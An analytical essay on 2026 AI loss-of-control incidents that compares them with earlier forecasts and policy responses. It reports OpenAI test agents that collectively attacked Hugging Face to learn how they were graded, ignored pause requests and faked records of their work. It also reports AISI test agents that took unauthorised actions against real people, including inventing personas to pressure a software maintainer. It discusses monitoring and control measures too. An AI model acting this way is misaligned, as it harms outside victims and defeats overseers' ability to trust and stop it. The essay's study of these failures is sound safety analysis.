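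METR's account is the best from outside OpenAI, but the company set limits on the investigation. The account concentrates on 7 to 13 July and doesn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from it. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation.

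One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call such a report independent. That seems too harsh, since METR took no payment beyond free computing credits, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to see more data. The report's account of the scale and sequence of events is probably about right. Its findings about motive are less certain because they depend partly on one AI model's interpretation of what other models wrote.

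### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller case. AISI calls it an incident, but it counts as a near miss here because AISI has found no resulting harm. Staff ran seven models through a hacking exercise on simulated networks, 122 times in all. They deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

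In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, which implies that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43.

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's overreach and dishonesty severe.

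The agents were apparently only trying to finish the exercise. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that no permitted solution existed, but they sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 in the attack | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Apparent motive | Learning how the test was scored | Finishing the exercise |
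| Main victim | Hugging Face | A software project and the people who maintain it |
| Known harm | Copied code and some exposed data | None found |
| First harmful act to detection | About nine days | About three days |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI's network monitoring | AISI's general security monitoring |

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and its explanation for what went wrong is that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had assumed that agents would use the internet to download tools. That assumption was reasonable at first, but newer models made it false and the set-up stayed the same, so this case meets all four conditions for an outdated threat model. However, AISI based the assumption on its experience with real systems rather than on an invented one.

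### Three texts from 2025

*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, become more capable. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute that month, takes nearly the opposite view. It describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and says this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

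The third text is OpenAI's safety framework, also from April 2025. It is the obvious company document to check because such frameworks depend on the kind of tests that went wrong.

| Feature of the incidents | AI 2027 | *AI as Normal Technology* | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acting together | Yes, in teams the company set up | No | No |
| Harm during testing, not after release | Partly: before release, but in research work | No | Partly: safeguards during development, only at the highest threshold |
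| Interest in how they were graded | Partly: honesty limited to what graders can check | Partly: models that deceive evaluators | Partly: models that hide their abilities |
| An outside victim | Partly: all of humanity, in one ending | No | Yes: cyberattack was a tracked risk |
| Weak basic security | Partly: against foreign spies | No: it expected basic precautions | Partly: mainly against theft of a model |

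AI 2027 is most accurate about the setting, in which the danger starts inside the company, among many copies of a model that the public can't use. In the scenario's January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into servers and evade detection if it escaped. Real agents broke into another company six months before that date, though they were pursuing a test score rather than their own survival.

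The story is less accurate about what the agents were like. Its Agent-4 is a capable schemer whose copies pursue a common plan, whereas OpenAI's agents got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and sometimes argued about ethics. OpenBrain's staff do wonder whether a model has learned honesty only about "the sorts of things the evaluation process can check", but the story doesn't suggest that agents might attack a third party to learn more about the grader.

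OpenAI's framework covered the hazard but not the stage at which it arose. It required safeguards before release once a model reached its "High" threshold for cyberattacks, but required safeguards during development only at "Critical", the next level up. The company would test a model to find out which level applied, and the framework did not treat the test itself as a danger. The framework also addressed the risk of models doing badly on purpose, whereas these agents cheated to do well.

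The table favours AI 2027 in two ways. Its five features were chosen after the fact from things that happened, so it doesn't penalise a text for predicting events that didn't. AI 2027 is also a long, detailed story, which gives it more chances to match than an essay making a general argument. Much of the story is set at dates that haven't arrived yet, including the theft of a model by Chinese spies in February 2027.

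### Closer predictions from 2026

Some less famous texts came closer, helped by being written within months of the events. Verma and Tkeshelashvili's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (29 April 2026) argued that policymakers should consider the risk that Anthropic's new hacking-capable model might escape control, as well as the risk that criminals might misuse it. Three months later, a model from the same family was responsible for most of what AISI found.

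*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026) makes the strongest case in this comparison for using an invented system. It describes a generic AI company, built from public documents, that uses coding agents on its own software. It defines loss of control as being unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the agents do in time to prevent serious harm. The analysis found gaps in how companies' published frameworks assign responsibility. That same month, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at a misbehaving test and let it run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a test.

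The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offered a scale of warning levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put the summer's incidents at Level 2. The scale doesn't fit them very well, because it sorts events by where the AI system was running, and these agents were running in tests but affected people outside them.

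Nobody seems to have predicted the details of these incidents. METR describes "recruiter" agents that looked for other agents with little of their budget left and persuaded them to run risky experiments for the group's benefit, even though the recruited agents would probably fail their own exercises as a result. A LessWrong commenter who had expected ruthless, deceptive behaviour in general admitted that they had not foreseen anything like this.

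### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised

Few people who publish a view of the future go back and list its mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, did so on 14 September, and named three:

- They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company develops and tests a model, as opposed to after wide release.
- They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
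- They had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in a field such as hacking.

They think their *continuity hypothesis*, that dangerous behaviour becomes visible gradually and early enough for people to respond, held up. The agents attracted wide publicity while they were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce.

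The evidence mostly supports this. About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained faked records of what an agent had done, but the fakes it found were small and obvious tests. Still, any set of known incidents will make agents look bad at hiding, because the ones that hid well aren't in it. The warnings of May and June were also visible early, but OpenAI didn't act on them in time, so a gradual increase in danger helps only if somebody is responsible for noticing it.

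### Alignment or security

Kapoor and Narayanan write that many AI safety researchers see the incidents as a failure of *alignment* (the models pursued aims their developers didn't intend), while many security engineers see them as the result of companies skipping ordinary precautions.

METR's findings support reading the incidents as alignment failures. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced similar cheating. AISI's agents are an even clearer example because they didn't break out of anything. They deceived people over the internet, which they had permission to use.

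In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Thallam (2026) argues that the failures came from faulty test environments that years-old standards would have prevented, and "weren't models outsmarting their keepers". Much of what OpenAI disclosed is consistent with this explanation. Many workloads shared one set of login details, and the company hadn't turned on its existing monitors of the models' written reasoning for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

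Thallam's version is slightly overstated, because the agents also used flaws that no one had known about. An old standard can't require a company to fix an unknown flaw, but it can require the company to keep its systems separate so that one flaw doesn't expose all of them.

The incident at OpenAI required both badly behaved agents and gaps in the test's isolation. The two camps disagree mainly about what to fund next. Kapoor and Narayanan would fund *control*, which means limiting and monitoring what agents can do, whatever their aims. They think known methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't consider control a solved problem and expect it to need steady investment as agents improve.

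Arithmetic gives their position some support. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 99.9% chance of refusing to start an attack, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one starts it is:

*1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%*

Some of OpenAI's agents refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical", but this didn't stop the rest. The calculation isn't decisive, because copies of one model don't decide independently, and successful training to refuse would work on every copy at once. Control also has a weakness, because each new model is better able to get past the same barriers.

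After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT. This result is hard to assign to either camp, because those instructions and software are partly restraints on the model and partly a way of telling it how to behave.

### Rules that changed

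OpenAI and AISI both revised their procedures within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from running and cuts back network access for research workloads |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| By 26 August | OpenAI requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
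| By 26 August | For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm |
| By mid-September | AISI says that staff must justify internet access for each test, and announces live monitoring and checks that exercises are solvable |

The 30-minute rule is the most telling of these because somebody now needs a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June somebody needed a reason to stop it.

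OpenAI also changed its threat model, replacing the criminal customer with a group of agents that share discoveries. Its technical report advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that limited human attention will slow it down. The incident may also be why OpenAI's November safety document arranges safeguards by stage, starting with research, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

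The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's more general proposal, which calls for companies to log such events systematically and have outsiders investigate the motives behind the worst. METR published it on 28 July, and OpenAI agreed to the Hugging Face investigation the next day. The agreement left out some of the questions METR most wanted answered, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

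The law has moved more slowly. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) pointed out that California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice already mentioned loss of control, although policymakers did not agree on what it meant. The incidents supply some concrete examples, but they have led to proposals more than to new statutes. In November, for example, Thallam suggested that Congress set up an incident-reporting regime.

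Most of the new rules address what went wrong in July. Carpenter and colleagues use the term *Lucretius problem* for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. A vivid incident can encourage this habit as easily as a vivid story. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble the one in July. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued on 3 December that companies had moved quickly to contain agents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control had fallen behind.

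### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a way to find a policy's weak points before events expose them. Anyone with a proposal has to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether everyone in the story is following their own incentives.

A vague proposal tends to fail at once, because its author can't say what anyone would do. Other proposals turn out to depend on a convenient assumption, as the group found while writing its own story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. It realised that neither country could check the other's compliance without technology that didn't exist yet, so it added to the story a crash programme to develop that technology. Doing so also changed what the group recommends in reality.

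A page of fiction could have shown OpenAI that its rule "we will monitor our agents and stop any dangerous test" needed a default for unclear cases. The story would need an alert and someone on call to receive it at a particular hour. That person would see odd network traffic from a test of hacking ability, where odd traffic is normal. Stopping the test would delay a major project, while letting it run would have no immediate drawback. An honest writer would probably have the person let it run, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

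The group acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. A story doesn't show which details its author is sure of. Writing one can also create false confidence, and the group thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring on a single scenario. It recommends policies that would work in many different futures, and writes several scenarios for that reason.

Scrutiny of this kind tests a policy against a scenario, so its value is limited by the quality of the scenario. It can't establish that the scenario is likely. Establishing that requires a scenario that contains claims events could contradict.

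### Predictions that can fail

In a *pre-mortem*, people assume that something has gone badly wrong and ask how it happened. The Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, on 15 October 2026. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

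The predictions make the exercise more useful than the scenarios would be alone, because a specific prediction can turn out to be false. An invented example is the prediction that the attackers will have used a model anyone can download. A story that doesn't happen hasn't been proved wrong, and a vague claim like "AI could play a role in a future attack" is nearly as hard to disprove.

Predictions about the first attack can be scored only if an attack happens. All nine would then be scored at once, and the results probably wouldn't be independent, since attackers who download a model also avoid account bans and company monitoring. One event could therefore make the forecasters look much more or less skilled than they are. Investigators may also never learn which model the attackers used, or may keep it secret.

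Probabilities would make the scoring fairer. A common measure is the *Brier score*:

*Score = (probability given − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose that in early 2026 two people had estimated the chance that an AI agent under test would break into an outside company by the end of the year, one at 5% and the other at 60%. With an outcome of 1, their scores would be about 0.90 and 0.16. One score is weak evidence about either person, but scores on 50 such questions would show whose scenarios deserve attention. The "partly" entries in the comparison of the three 2025 texts can't be scored this way, and two fair-minded readers could fill them in differently.

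Safety teams could make such forecasts about their own tests. In June 2026, OpenAI could have asked its staff how likely it was that an agent in one of its tests would reach an outside company's systems within three months. A low estimate would have proved wrong by mid-July, and a high one would have made it hard to justify running the test.
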